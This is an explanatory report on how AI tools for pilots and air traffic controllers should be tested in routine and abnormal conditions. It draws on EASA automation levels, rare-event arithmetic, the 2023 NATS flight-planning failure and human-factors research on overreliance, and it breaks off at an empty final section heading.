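# Testing AI tools for aviation in routine and abnormal operations

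## Routine and abnormal operation, and the AI tools being tested

AI tools for aviation are computer systems that help pilots fly aircraft and help air traffic controllers keep those aircraft apart. Most of them use machine learning, in which developers collect a large set of past examples, such as radar tracks or images of runways, and a program fits a model to them. These tools differ from the autopilots and warning systems that cockpits have had for decades. Kirwan (2025) writes in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that conventional automation, given stable inputs, does exactly what a programmer specified, and that an analyst can explain all of it. Nobody can work out a learned model's behaviour from its code in that way, so the argument that the tool is safe has to rely more on testing.

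Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, point out that the safety of an AI system depends on how it interacts with other equipment, with people following procedures, and with the conditions of the day. Tests therefore need to cover a pilot or controller working with the tool in a particular set of conditions, not just the software alone. The choice of conditions matters a great deal, and discussing it requires some vocabulary.

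### Routine operation, abnormal conditions and emergencies

Routine operation is day-to-day work that follows plan and procedure, with plenty of variation. A crew that lands ten minutes late in a gusty crosswind, within the aircraft's limits, is in routine operation. So is a tower controller who fits a departure between two arrivals and then has to widen the gap because the first arrival is slow to leave the runway.

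An abnormal condition is any departure from plan that routine procedures do not cover. It can be fairly mild. If the flaps, the wing panels that let an aircraft fly slowly, jam halfway out, the crew must land faster than usual and would prefer a longer runway, but they have time to work through a checklist. For a tower controller, an abnormal condition might be an aircraft that bursts a tyre on landing and stops on the only runway while four others are inbound.

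An emergency is an abnormal condition that threatens lives and needs immediate action. Examples include smoke filling the cockpit or, for a tower controller, a truck driving onto the runway in front of an aircraft seconds from touchdown.

The boundary between routine and abnormal operation is blurry. A go-around, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away, looks routine because crews train for it and have a standard procedure. But Kirwan, describing a digital assistant for remote control towers, lists it as a deviation from normal that requires the controller to step in. The boundary depends partly on what the designers built the tool to handle, and a test team has to define it explicitly.

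The literature uses several terms for routine and abnormal operation, and they are not equivalent. Stroeve and colleagues contrast "normal variability" with "non-nominal or failure conditions". In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, asked developers to look beyond "nominal cases" to "degraded modes", meaning cases where the AI system itself does not perform as expected. In *Off Nominal Testing*, a page of NASA's software handbook, "off-nominal" describes a system's behaviour, not the situation around it. Out-of-range data or an unpredicted sequence of events may cause this behaviour, but NASA also counts a harmless, working function as off-nominal if it is not in the requirements.

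The term "off-nominal testing" can refer to different tests. An engineer who reports it may have fed corrupted data to the software on a simulated calm day, or may have simulated an engine fire while the software worked perfectly. Passing one of these tests is little evidence that the software would pass the other.

### The test grid

It helps to separate whether the situation is routine or abnormal from whether the tool is working correctly. A tool fails when its output is wrong, late or missing, and this can happen in either kind of situation. The four possible combinations form the test grid. The examples below all use one imagined tool, which predicts the paths of aircraft and flags pairs that will come too close.

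| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Routine situation | An airliner climbs as usual. The tool predicts that it will pass safely above crossing traffic, and it does. | A heavily loaded airliner climbs more slowly than the tool predicts. The screen shows no conflict where there is one. |
| Abnormal situation | An airliner loses cabin pressure and descends steeply. The tool follows the descent and flags an aircraft below in good time. | An airliner makes the same steep descent. The tool keeps predicting an ordinary one and flags the aircraft below too late. |

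The two dimensions can vary separately, but one can affect the other. In the bottom-right cell, the abnormal situation causes the tool to fail because the model learned from ordinary descents. Engineers call an input that differs from the training data in this way "out-of-distribution". But a tool can also fail during routine operation because of a faulty sensor, and it can perform well in an emergency. A tester who always varies both dimensions together cannot tell which one caused a problem.

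The label "wrong" also covers tool failures that differ in how easy they are to notice. A controller will notice a blank screen at once but may never notice a climb prediction that is off by a few hundred feet.

The grid also doesn't determine how a trial turns out, because the person has yet to act. When the tool is wrong, much depends on whether the pilot or controller catches the error. Following a wrong tool, or failing to check it, is overreliance; researchers also write about complacency and automation bias. A controller can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct warning. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, lists both over-trust and under-trust among the problems that AI brings.

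### What the tools do, and who decides

AI tools for pilots and controllers predict, alert, advise or act, and some do several of these. A predictive tool might estimate how fast an aircraft will climb. An alerting tool might warn of two aircraft on converging paths. An advisory tool proposes a course of action. For example, Kirwan describes a cockpit assistant that helps a crew choose another airport when weather closes their destination, weighing fuel, distance, runway length and passengers' connections. The remote-tower assistant in the same work is a tool that acts. It carries out repetitive tasks for the controller and can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them.

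The AI tools being tested are mostly specialised models rather than chatbots. Kirwan reads the European Union's AI Act as ruling out large language models for safety-critical systems at present, because such models sometimes invent answers. This may change, as EASA put language models on the agenda of its AI conference in September 2026.

EASA classifies the tools by how much they leave to the person. It first considers four functions that designers can automate (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), and then who has authority, meaning the ability to make a decision without the other party's approval. The March 2024 concept paper sets out six levels.

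| EASA level | What the AI does | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | A predicted climb rate on a controller's screen |
| 1B: human assistance | Supports a choice between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Carries out actions automatically, under the person's direction | Full | An assistant that configures the aircraft for its approach |
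| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Makes some decisions and acts on them, under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot in a reduced-crew cockpit |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, while a person can override it for safety | Limited, upon alerting | A fleet of drones whose operator ends one flight after an alert |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts alone | Not applicable | An operation with no person involved |

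Three of the six levels give the person full authority, so that column does not distinguish them. The person's job changes between 1B and 2A. At 1B, the pilot weighs a suggestion and makes the choice. At 2A, the system can proceed by itself, for instance by continuing an automatic landing, and the pilot must monitor it and override it if necessary. Kirwan puts the critical threshold one step higher, between 2A and 2B, arguing that a system that can take the initiative and negotiate with its human colleagues is unlike anything in today's airliner cockpits.

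Developers classify their own system once, according to the most it can do, and EASA tells them to assume the higher level when in doubt. The level does not change with the phase of flight or when part of the system degrades. "Full authority" therefore describes the system's design, and a controller with a dozen aircraft on frequency and a distress call coming in may not have the seconds needed to use that authority. EASA acknowledges this in its September 2026 paper, which warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that authorities ask developers whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

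The scheme is still changing. The September paper describes four broad levels, including a new Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information but has no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision. The earlier guidance stopped at Level 2. A draft third edition of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends it to Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. Research on cockpit and tower assistants mostly uses the labels 1A to 3B.

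### Simulations, maturity and declared limits

A human-in-the-loop simulation is a simulator trial in which real pilots or controllers work with the tool and their actions change what happens next. If a controller turns an aircraft left, the rest of the scenario unfolds from that turn. A replay of recorded traffic can show what the tool would have advised on the day, but not what pilots or controllers would have done with the advice.

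The technology readiness level (TRL) scale rates a technology's maturity in nine steps, from basic principles at TRL 1 to proven use in operation at TRL 9. TRL 5 and 6 usually mean that a prototype works in a realistic setting, such as a good simulator. A TRL describes how far development has come, but not which conditions the prototype was tested under.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated range of conditions in which an AI component should work. For a camera system that guides landings, it might specify daylight, a minimum visibility and certain kinds of runway marking. EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "ODD" for the finer description of the AI component. Developers use the ODD to select training data and to monitor the data the model receives in service.

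An abnormal condition can fall inside or outside the ODD. Fog below the stated minimum is outside, and a well-designed system may be able to detect this and warn the crew. The steep descent after a loss of cabin pressure is harder to classify, because its altitudes and speeds could all lie within the declared ranges even though the training data contain hardly any descents like it. The ODD defines where the component should work, but the training data that developers manage to collect may not cover all of it, and rare events are especially likely to be underrepresented.

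### What is in service in late 2026

AI tools that supply information have entered service, but the evidence suggests that tools that advise or act in the cockpit and the tower are still in research. In 2025 Kirwan wrote that Level 1A, machine-learning support, already existed. In July 2026 Stroeve and colleagues placed AI in the cockpit and the air traffic operations room at technology readiness levels (TRL) 1 to 6, in research and development, not live operation. They added that no AI system with a medium level of automation was active in aviation.

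The first of those two statements needs updating. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched SMART, which combines roughly 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026). *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (Broderick, 2026) reported that the FAA had taken its AI system nationwide by 11 November.

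SMART, though, is a planning aid for traffic managers, who balance the flow of flights across a region ahead of time, while controllers issue the instructions that keep individual aircraft apart. WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026) reported that controllers retain the final decision. That would put SMART somewhere in Level 1 on EASA's scale, which the FAA does not use. Its launch does not show that assistants giving moment-to-moment advice to pilots or tower controllers have moved beyond laboratory testing.

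Those assistants exist as prototypes. Kirwan's examples come from HAIKU, a European research project. Besides the diversion and remote-tower assistants, they include one that directs a startled pilot to the right instruments after a sudden event. In 2025 Kirwan described these designs as relatively early, though licensed pilots and controllers were already trying the prototypes in human-in-the-loop simulations. HAIKU also has a tool that helps tower controllers at Alicante sequence aircraft for the runway. Stroeve and colleagues place it at technology readiness level (TRL) 5 to 6. Evidence about how people use such assistants in abnormal conditions has to come mainly from simulators, and someone must first choose which conditions to simulate.

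## Why good results in routine operation do not show safety in abnormal operation

Routine traffic is the easiest to simulate, and an AI tool will operate in it nearly all the time. If controllers make fewer mistakes with the tool than without it over a few hundred simulated routine approaches, that result is useful, but it does not show that the tool is safe. Abnormal conditions seldom occur in such simulations, they carry far more risk than their frequency suggests, and a tool's performance in routine conditions is a poor guide to its performance in abnormal ones.

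### Why routine results do not carry over

Even mild abnormal events, such as go-arounds, are rare. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, put go-arounds at one to three in every 1,000 flights, and Figuet (2023) found between 1.5 and 6 per 1,000 approaches at large European airports. A loss of cabin pressure is far rarer.

Test teams can stage abnormal events, but some are reluctant to. *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing* (Foyle and Hooey, 2003) describes planning talks for one new system in which the tests seemed to have the unstated aim of demonstrating its benefits. An engineer agreed that abnormal scenarios were important but feared they would "contaminate" the routine data. That fear is reasonable, since a pilot who has just braked hard to avoid a collision may taxi differently on the next run. But a trial that leaves out abnormal events to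 protect its routine data provides no evidence about how the system performs in them.

Tests limited to routine operation leave out conditions that contribute to many loss-of-control accidents. In *Aircraft Loss-of-Control Accident Analysis*, Belcastro and Foster reviewed 126 accidents from 1979 to 2009 in which crews lost control of the aircraft or the aircraft lost some of its ability to respond. System faults, failures or errors contributed to 45% of them, and external hazards such as icing and wind shear contributed to 48%; some accidents involved both. The Flight Safety Foundation, citing the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), reports that in-flight loss of control made up 3% of all accidents in 2015 but 33% of fatal ones.

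The 45% and 48% are not risks per flight, because the review included no flights that ended safely. Some of the hazards, such as light icing, can also be part of routine operation. But serious system failures affect far fewer than 45% of flights, so they are heavily overrepresented among these accidents.

A developer cannot easily extrapolate from good routine results to abnormal operation, because the inputs, the workload and the time available all change together. In *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian and Barshi (2003) studied 107 reports that pilots had filed with the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In one, an aircraft's electrical system failed close to the ground. The events took less than four minutes, and some coincided with radio calls and changes of speed and altitude. In many others, one pilot worked on the problem and left the other to fly, navigate and talk to controllers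 alone.

Pilots file these reports voluntarily and nobody verifies them, so they cannot show how often such events happen, but they do illustrate the conditions in which an AI tool would have to work. An electrical failure may corrupt the tool's inputs, while the pilot who would normally check its output has fewer working instruments and less time to read them. A careful pilot can make up for a tool's occasional errors in a routine trial, but an abnormal condition can make the tool less reliable and the pilot less able to check it at the same time.

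### The arithmetic of rare conditions

A tool can improve routine safety and still raise the total risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that abnormal conditions occur in 1 of 1,000 operations, and that a "failure" is any operation that ends with two aircraft dangerously close. The tool lowers the failure rate in routine operation from 1 to 0.5 per 10,000, but raises it in abnormal conditions from 1% to 10%.

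| In 10 million operations | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9,990,000 routine | 999 (1 per 10,000) | About 500 (0.5 per 10,000) |
| 10,000 abnormal | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 1,099 (1.10 per 10,000) | About 1,500 (1.50 per 10,000) |

The tool prevents about 500 routine failures and adds 900 abnormal ones. Total failures would stay the same if it added only 500, which corresponds to an abnormal failure rate of about 6%. The overall failure rate is (1 − *p*)*r* + *pa*, where *p* is the share of operations that are abnormal, *r* is the routine failure rate and *a* is the abnormal failure rate, and a routine trial measures only *r*.

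Two weakened safeguards can raise the failure rate from 0.5 per 10,000 operations to 10%. If the tool is wrong once in 200 routine operations and the controller misses one in 100 of its errors, one operation in 20,000 fails, or 0.5 per 10,000. If an abnormal condition makes the tool wrong one time in five and the hurried controller misses half of those errors, one operation in ten fails.

Running more ordinary traffic is a slow way to discover this. If a team picks 500 operations at random, there is about a 61% chance (0.999^500) that none is abnormal. If an abnormal case does appear, the controller will probably handle it well, because nine in ten go well even with this tool. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one abnormal failure, the team needs about 29 abnormal cases, which takes around 29,000 random operations.

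Researchers can stage rare events in a simulator, but they still observe few pilots. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues note in *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen* that a simulator study may involve only 8 to 10 pilots, which is often enough to evaluate routine performance but too few to support conclusions about off-nominal events. If the true failure rate is 10%, a study in which ten pilots each face one staged event has about a 35% chance of recording no failures.

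### The UK flight-planning failure of August 2023

Conventional software can also work well for years and then stop on a rare input. This happened to a rule-based program that NATS, which runs en-route air traffic control over the UK, used to process flight plans. The program took in plans from Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, and extracted the part of each route that crossed UK airspace. NATS reports that the program entered service in September 2018 and handled over 15 million plans without causing a delay before it stopped.

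On 28 August 2023 it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) later appointed an independent panel to investigate, and the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reconstructs what happened:

1. The software found the waypoint, a named position on the route, where the flight would enter UK airspace.
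2. It then looked for an exit waypoint that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them later.
3. It tried Deauville, in northern France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there the code meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The software now had a flight that left UK airspace long before entering it. It shut itself down, as designed, to keep corrupt data away from controllers.
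5. The backup system ran the same code on the same plan and shut down too.

All of this took about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour compared with a typical busy rate of 700 to 800, so NATS limited the number of flights. Airlines cancelled over 1,500 flights, according to the UK Transport Secretary's *Statement following publication of NATS report* (2023). The panel found no reports of safety occurrences resulting directly from the failure, so the case is evidence only about how software fails.

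Nothing was wrong with the flight. NATS identified six attributes of the flight plan that together caused the failure. If any one had been missing, the software would have processed the plan normally. Duplicate codes alone are common, and over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share one. NATS had tested the software on large volumes of historic and simulated plans, but the formal test programme did not include this combination.

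NATS argues correctly that nobody could test every combination. But the design document described the problem of duplicate waypoints, and the supplier's programmers left out the necessary logic. NASA warns in its software handbook that engineers often treat off-nominal behaviour as an afterthought and leave it out of requirements and tests. In this case somebody had thought of it, but large-scale testing on mostly ordinary plans still did not expose the omission.

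The 15 million successes also do not rule out rare failures. A standard statistical rule holds that after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Here, that would be one failure in 5 million plans, or roughly one every 20 months at the system's average volume.

The rule also applies only if the software stayed the same, but the supplier rewrote it in 2021. In a July 2024 addendum, the CAA panel reported that the 2018 version had a separate check, unknown to NATS, that would have sent this plan to staff and continued processing the rest. The rewritten version lacked that check. Some of those 15 million plans had therefore gone through the earlier version, which this plan would not have stopped.

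### Is routine performance what matters most?

Most flying is routine, so a small safety gain there, multiplied over millions of flights, could outweigh a large loss in rare conditions. Accident data give this some support. According to a working paper for ICAO, about 65% of accidents happen during approach and landing, which are part of every normal flight. The paper also reports that over 16 years, just over half of landing excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, followed a stable approach.

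The arithmetic above already weights routine operation by how often it occurs. If abnormal conditions occur in 1 of 10,000 operations instead of 1 of 1,000, the same tool cuts the total from 1.01 to 0.60 failures per 10,000 operations, even with its 10% abnormal failure rate. The tool reduces total failures as long as abnormal conditions occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,800 operations. So the objection may well be right about a particular tool, but a developer has to measure the abnormal failure rate to find out. The ICAO figures cannot replace that measurement, because approach and landing are phases of flight that can be routine or abnormal. In the excursions that followed a stable approach, the aircraft became unstable during the landing.

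### Can the person simply ignore the tool?

Most designs for pilots and controllers leave the person with full authority. A trained controller who distrusts the tool in an emergency can disregard it and work as before, so the failure rate in abnormal operation should stay at 1%. Burian and Barshi found that crews usually dealt well with emergencies they had trained for, which gives some basis for confidence in trained people.

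However, the 10% in the example is the rate for the controller and the tool together, so it already includes cases where the controller overrides bad advice. Anyone who objects that people will ignore the tool is predicting a lower rate, and only a test in abnormal conditions can confirm that. Burian and Barshi also found that training had covered few of the types of situation that pilots met.

If the tool fails to flag a conflict, the controller has no advice to reject and must notice the conflict unaided. A meta-analysis used in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) documents that pilots do miss unexpected events. Automation may make this worse by reducing people's awareness of the situation, and *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen* cautions that the loss may matter little until an off-nominal event occurs. A routine trial could therefore record lower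 workload without revealing the harm from reduced awareness. For pilots' decision aids, *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) recommends realistic test scenarios that include mentally demanding situations and "edge cases".

### Can developers restrict the tool to routine conditions?

A more promising idea is to switch the tool off whenever conditions stop being routine. Software could do this by monitoring whether conditions stay within the ODD. On the invented numbers, the tool keeps its routine gain, the controller stays at the old 1% in abnormal conditions, and the total falls to 0.60 per 10,000.

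That figure assumes that the tool always stops in time and that stopping does no harm. But a monitor can miss an abnormal situation that stays inside the ODD, as the steep descent after a loss of cabin pressure might. A controller who takes over in the middle of a problem is also in a worse position than one who was working unaided all along. Suppose that the monitor misses half of the abnormal conditions, and that in the other half the handover doubles the controller's failure rate to 2%. The average failure rate is then 6%, the break-even point at which the tool has no net benefit.

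The UK software shut down as designed, and the disruption came from what followed. Staff normally entered by hand only the few plans that the system rejected, so the control centre at Swanwick had just seven terminals for the job. The controllers' system held four hours of stored plans, but these grew less accurate as flights changed, and NATS found that its teams disagreed about how much time the stored plans gave them. The problem plan also stayed at the front of the queue, so the software received it again and shut down each time engineers reconnected the systems. Engineers called the supplier after four hours, and the supplier estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

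A cockpit handover allows much less time. In one report that Burian and Barshi studied, an aircraft lost both generators, and with them the autopilot and the main flight instruments. The crew had to fly by hand on standby instruments while working out what had failed, and they could not follow an instruction to turn.

If a tool is restricted to routine conditions, testing therefore also has to cover the moment those conditions end. A trial should begin with the person using the tool normally, then introduce the abnormal condition and record whether the tool stops, how the person finds out, and how well they manage the next few minutes. Routine runs are also needed to count how often the monitor switches the tool off wrongly. If this happens in 1 of 100 routine operations, and abnormal conditions occur in 1 of 1,000 operations, controllers will face about ten needless handovers for every abnormal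 condition.

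## How pilots and controllers perform when a usually reliable tool is wrong

A controller can tell that something has changed when a tool switches itself off, but has to find the error when the tool stays on and gives a wrong answer. Someone who has watched the tool give hundreds of right answers has little reason to look. Researchers have studied this problem for decades, but few of their experiments involve machine learning. Most use conventional automation or simulated aids that the experimenters programmed to fail at a chosen moment.

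Many of the findings on conventional aids probably apply to AI tools too, since they concern how people use a source that is nearly always right. But AI tools may be harder to work with, because a learned model's errors may follow no pattern that its users can recognise. A conventional aid fails in situations its rules don't cover, and controllers can learn which those are.

### How a reliable tool changes its user

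A controller who is new to the imagined conflict-prediction tool from the test grid might at first work out each crossing unaided and compare the result with the screen. The two nearly always agree. Pilots are calling and other aircraft need attention, so the controller starts to skip checks that take time and rarely turn up a discrepancy.

In a talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) presents a model in which how likely operators are to look at a display depends on how much it stands out, how much effort it takes to look there, how often they expect something to happen there, and how much it matters. When a tool is rarely wrong, operators expect something to happen on its display less often, so they look elsewhere. On an ordinary day the controller may well do more good by attending to other aircraft, so looking elsewhere isn't carelessness.

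Controllers who check less know less about the traffic. Wickens also points to the generation effect, which is that people remember actions they chose themselves better than actions something else chose. A controller who decided to hold an aircraft at 33,000 feet will probably remember doing so. If software chose the level, the controller may have to look it up, and will need longer to understand a conflict involving that aircraft.

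People also lose skills when they rely on a tool to do the work. For example, pilots who depend on the autopilot get worse at flying by hand. This loss is presumably slow, so an afternoon's simulator trial will not detect it in controllers who have worked without the tool for their whole careers.

An abnormal condition can strain both the tool and its user, so the tool may fail when the person is busiest. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. Participants resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation had missed when their workload rose above their own average, and also when their fatigue increased.

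People can stop checking within a single session. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993 that after about 20 minutes, operators were much worse at detecting failures if the automation's reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

In a 1996 study, Molloy and Parasuraman tested how well people notice a single automation failure. One group ran a flight simulation that combined tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring, a second did only the monitoring, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. In the full simulation, participants were worse at noticing the automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they had manual control. Participants also caught the failure more often when it came in the first ten minutes of the half-hour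 session than when it came in the last ten. A trial is therefore likely to overstate how well controllers would catch a failure at work if their only task is to watch the tool, or if the failure always comes early.

### Missing an event and following bad advice

Researchers call it an error of omission when a controller misses a conflict that the tool failed to flag, and an error of commission when a controller issues a bad turn because the tool recommended it. In the second case, the controller can at least see the recommendation and question it. A tool that both alerts and advises can cause either error, so a test for only one doesn't measure the other.

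The best-known evidence on omissions by working controllers comes from Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*. In a simulation of a future system where pilots and controllers share decisions, they gave experienced, fully qualified controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it. This comparison shows that the aid made the conflict easier to miss, so the conflict's difficulty alone doesn't explain the misses.

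Griffiths and colleagues compared two versions of an aid that missed the same conflicts. Each group of 102 students worked through three half-hour scenarios containing 30 conflicts in total. The automation handled 24 of these (80%) and missed six. In one group, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same level, and the participant decided which pairs needed action. In the other group, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Participants with this more automated version took longer to resolve the conflicts it missed.

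A control room would soon stop using a tool that misses one conflict in five. Participants also encountered two failures every half hour, so they had good reason to stay alert. The delay could be longer with a tool that fails once a year, although trained controllers may do better than students.

In the same experiment, participants resolved more of the conflicts that the automation missed when their trust in it was above their own average. But in an earlier study by the same team, rising trust had made people slower to respond to failures. Developers therefore can't use trust questionnaires to predict how well controllers will cope when a tool fails.

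Wickens describes a study of commission errors in which 48 participants with prior air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended manoeuvres to resolve conflicts. The aid worked perfectly for several blocks of traffic, then recommended a manoeuvre that would put the aircraft in conflict with another one. It greatly improved participants' performance while it was right, but greatly harmed their performance when it first failed.

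People can also go wrong when a tool makes no explicit recommendation. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose a diversion airport with different kinds of AI support. In one scenario, the researchers counted choosing Hanover without considering the traffic there as overreliance. The estimated rate of overreliance with continuous hints and no recommendations was four times that of the unaided group, but the confidence interval began at 0.56 times, so the data are also compatible with a reduction. The researchers noted that the system highlighted slightly wet runways in red, which may have biased pilots against usable airports.

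People can still reject a tool's advice. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* models how 24 participants used a 90% reliable aid over thousands of conflict-detection decisions. It attributes their limited misuse of the advice to inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response.

Controllers can also be too sceptical. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors* follows up an experiment in which controllers received advice that, unknown to them, copied their own earlier solutions. They rejected it in 25% of cases. Some rejections may reflect inconsistency, since a controller may solve the same conflict differently on another day. If the tool is always wrong in a trial, every rejection counts as a success, so testers also need runs with correct advice to distinguish good judgement from general distrust.

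### How often pilots miss unexpected events

Most simulator studies yield only one surprising event per pilot, and so very little data. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009), from a NASA-linked project, pooled 26 studies to get better estimates. It included only events, such as a warning light or an aircraft on the runway, that had a clear onset and a measurable response. Pilots had no advance notice of these events and missed 32% of them, although they could have seen them by looking in the right place.

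| Comparison | Higher miss rate | Lower miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot's first unexpected event, against later ones | 48% | 29% |
| With a "highway-in-the-sky" display, against without | 45% | 22% |
| With a head-up display, against without | 39% | 31% |
| Errors in a controller's clearance sent as text only, against text and voice | 69% | 38% |

A highway-in-the-sky display draws the planned route as a path in the air for the pilot to follow. In these studies it was on the instrument panel, and the unexpected events happened outside the window. The display was correct, but it apparently held the pilots' attention while something else went wrong, so a tool can make abnormal operation more dangerous even when its output is correct. This case belongs in the test grid's cell for an abnormal situation with the tool right, which a team that tests only tool failures would leave empty.

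The clearance errors are closer to wrong advice from an AI tool. Some were impossible, such as an instruction to climb to a level below the aircraft. Others looked acceptable but were inappropriate, such as an instruction to turn onto an occupied taxiway. When the clearance came only as text, pilots missed 54% of the impossible ones and 85% of the inappropriate ones. Adding voice cut the share of inappropriate ones they missed to 50%. If the same holds for AI advice, a trial that uses only impossible errors will overstate how well pilots catch mistakes.

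These percentages should not be used directly in a safety calculation. The pooled studies differed in many ways besides the displays, so some of the differences in the percentages may have other causes. *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2010), the full report on the project, lists small samples and the inclusion of single-pilot crews among the limitations. In an airliner, a second pilot might catch what the first one misses.

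The project also pooled response times, but most comparisons had too few data to reach statistical significance. This gap matters because a pilot who notices a truck on the runway after ten seconds may count as having detected it but have no time to avoid it. Trials of AI tools need to record both whether and when the person noticed a problem.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Griffiths and colleagues found a larger delay with the tool that did more of the work. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined whether this pattern holds generally. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the automation does more of a task, or if it chooses and carries out an action rather than only gathering and analysing information.

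Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. The correlations range from −1, where a measure always falls as the degree of automation rises, to +1, where it always rises.

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
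| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | −0.24 | 12 |

More automation improved performance when it worked but worsened it when it failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Workload also dropped, but the drop fell just short of statistical significance.

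The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In these experiments, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, although the second figure appears to rest on only two of them. The boundary between analysing information and selecting actions would fall roughly between Levels 1A and 1B on EASA's scale, below the step from 2A to 2B that Kirwan considers critical. If the meta-analysis is right, even a tool that only suggests actions and leaves the person with full authority needs careful testing for failures.

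In an experiment by Wickens and his colleagues, some participants steered a simulated robotic arm by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After hours of practice and six trials in which the system worked correctly, it used the wrong coordinates, and the line led into a table. The autopilot gave the best results when the coordinates were right and the worst when they were wrong. The guidance line alone improved on manual control with very little downside.

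The evidence has weaknesses. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, and the ranking method can hide real effects. For example, the meta-analysis counted Metzger and Parasuraman's study as a zero for both routine and failure performance, although they reported that the reliable aid improved performance and the inaccurate one worsened it.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea under far more realistic conditions. Licensed nuclear operating crews carried out procedures in a full-scope power plant simulator with different degrees of automated support. The crews were more aware of the situation when they had more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign of the expected harm to performance when something failed, or of the expected change in workload. They concluded that designers should be cautious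 about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had staged the wrong failure. The automation was a computerised system that guided crews through test procedures, and it kept working. The staged failure was a valve in the plant that did not close. It would be no surprise if a working aid helped a crew manage a broken valve, and more automation might well help more.

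They also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure conditions, and that with only eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference. Their last objection was that operators had to say which plant parameters were important in the awareness measure, when the relevant question was whether they knew the current values. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

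Several of the people who wrote this reply had also written the meta-analysis, so they were defending their own result, but their point about the valve is still convincing. In the test grid, the nuclear crews faced an abnormal situation with a tool that was right, while the meta-analysis covers people whose tool had failed. Both findings can be true of the same tool, which could help a crew through one engine fire but leave them worse off than an unaided crew when it misreads another.

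Jamieson and Skraaning have a stronger case when they doubt that experiments with students can predict how expert crews perform. In an earlier exchange, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. Wickens and colleagues concede that the question remains open for real work settings.

The debate has since shifted to what counts as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) reviews three aviation safety events that do not fit a narrow definition. The UK flight-planning software would also be hard to classify, because it shut itself down as its designers intended. A response, *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), expresses doubt that a list of failure types would directly show how to prevent them, but suggests that it could help test teams identify hazards.

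Developers can design an informative trial before the two camps agree, because the dispute already shows what the trial should include. The same crews should work with and without the tool, in routine and abnormal situations, and the tool should fail in some of the runs. Those failures should include believable wrong answers as well as blank screens. To measure awareness, developers can pause the simulation and ask the crews about the current traffic, such as which of two aircraft is higher. They should also work out beforehand how many crews they need to detect a difference that would affect safety.

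### Recent trials with controllers

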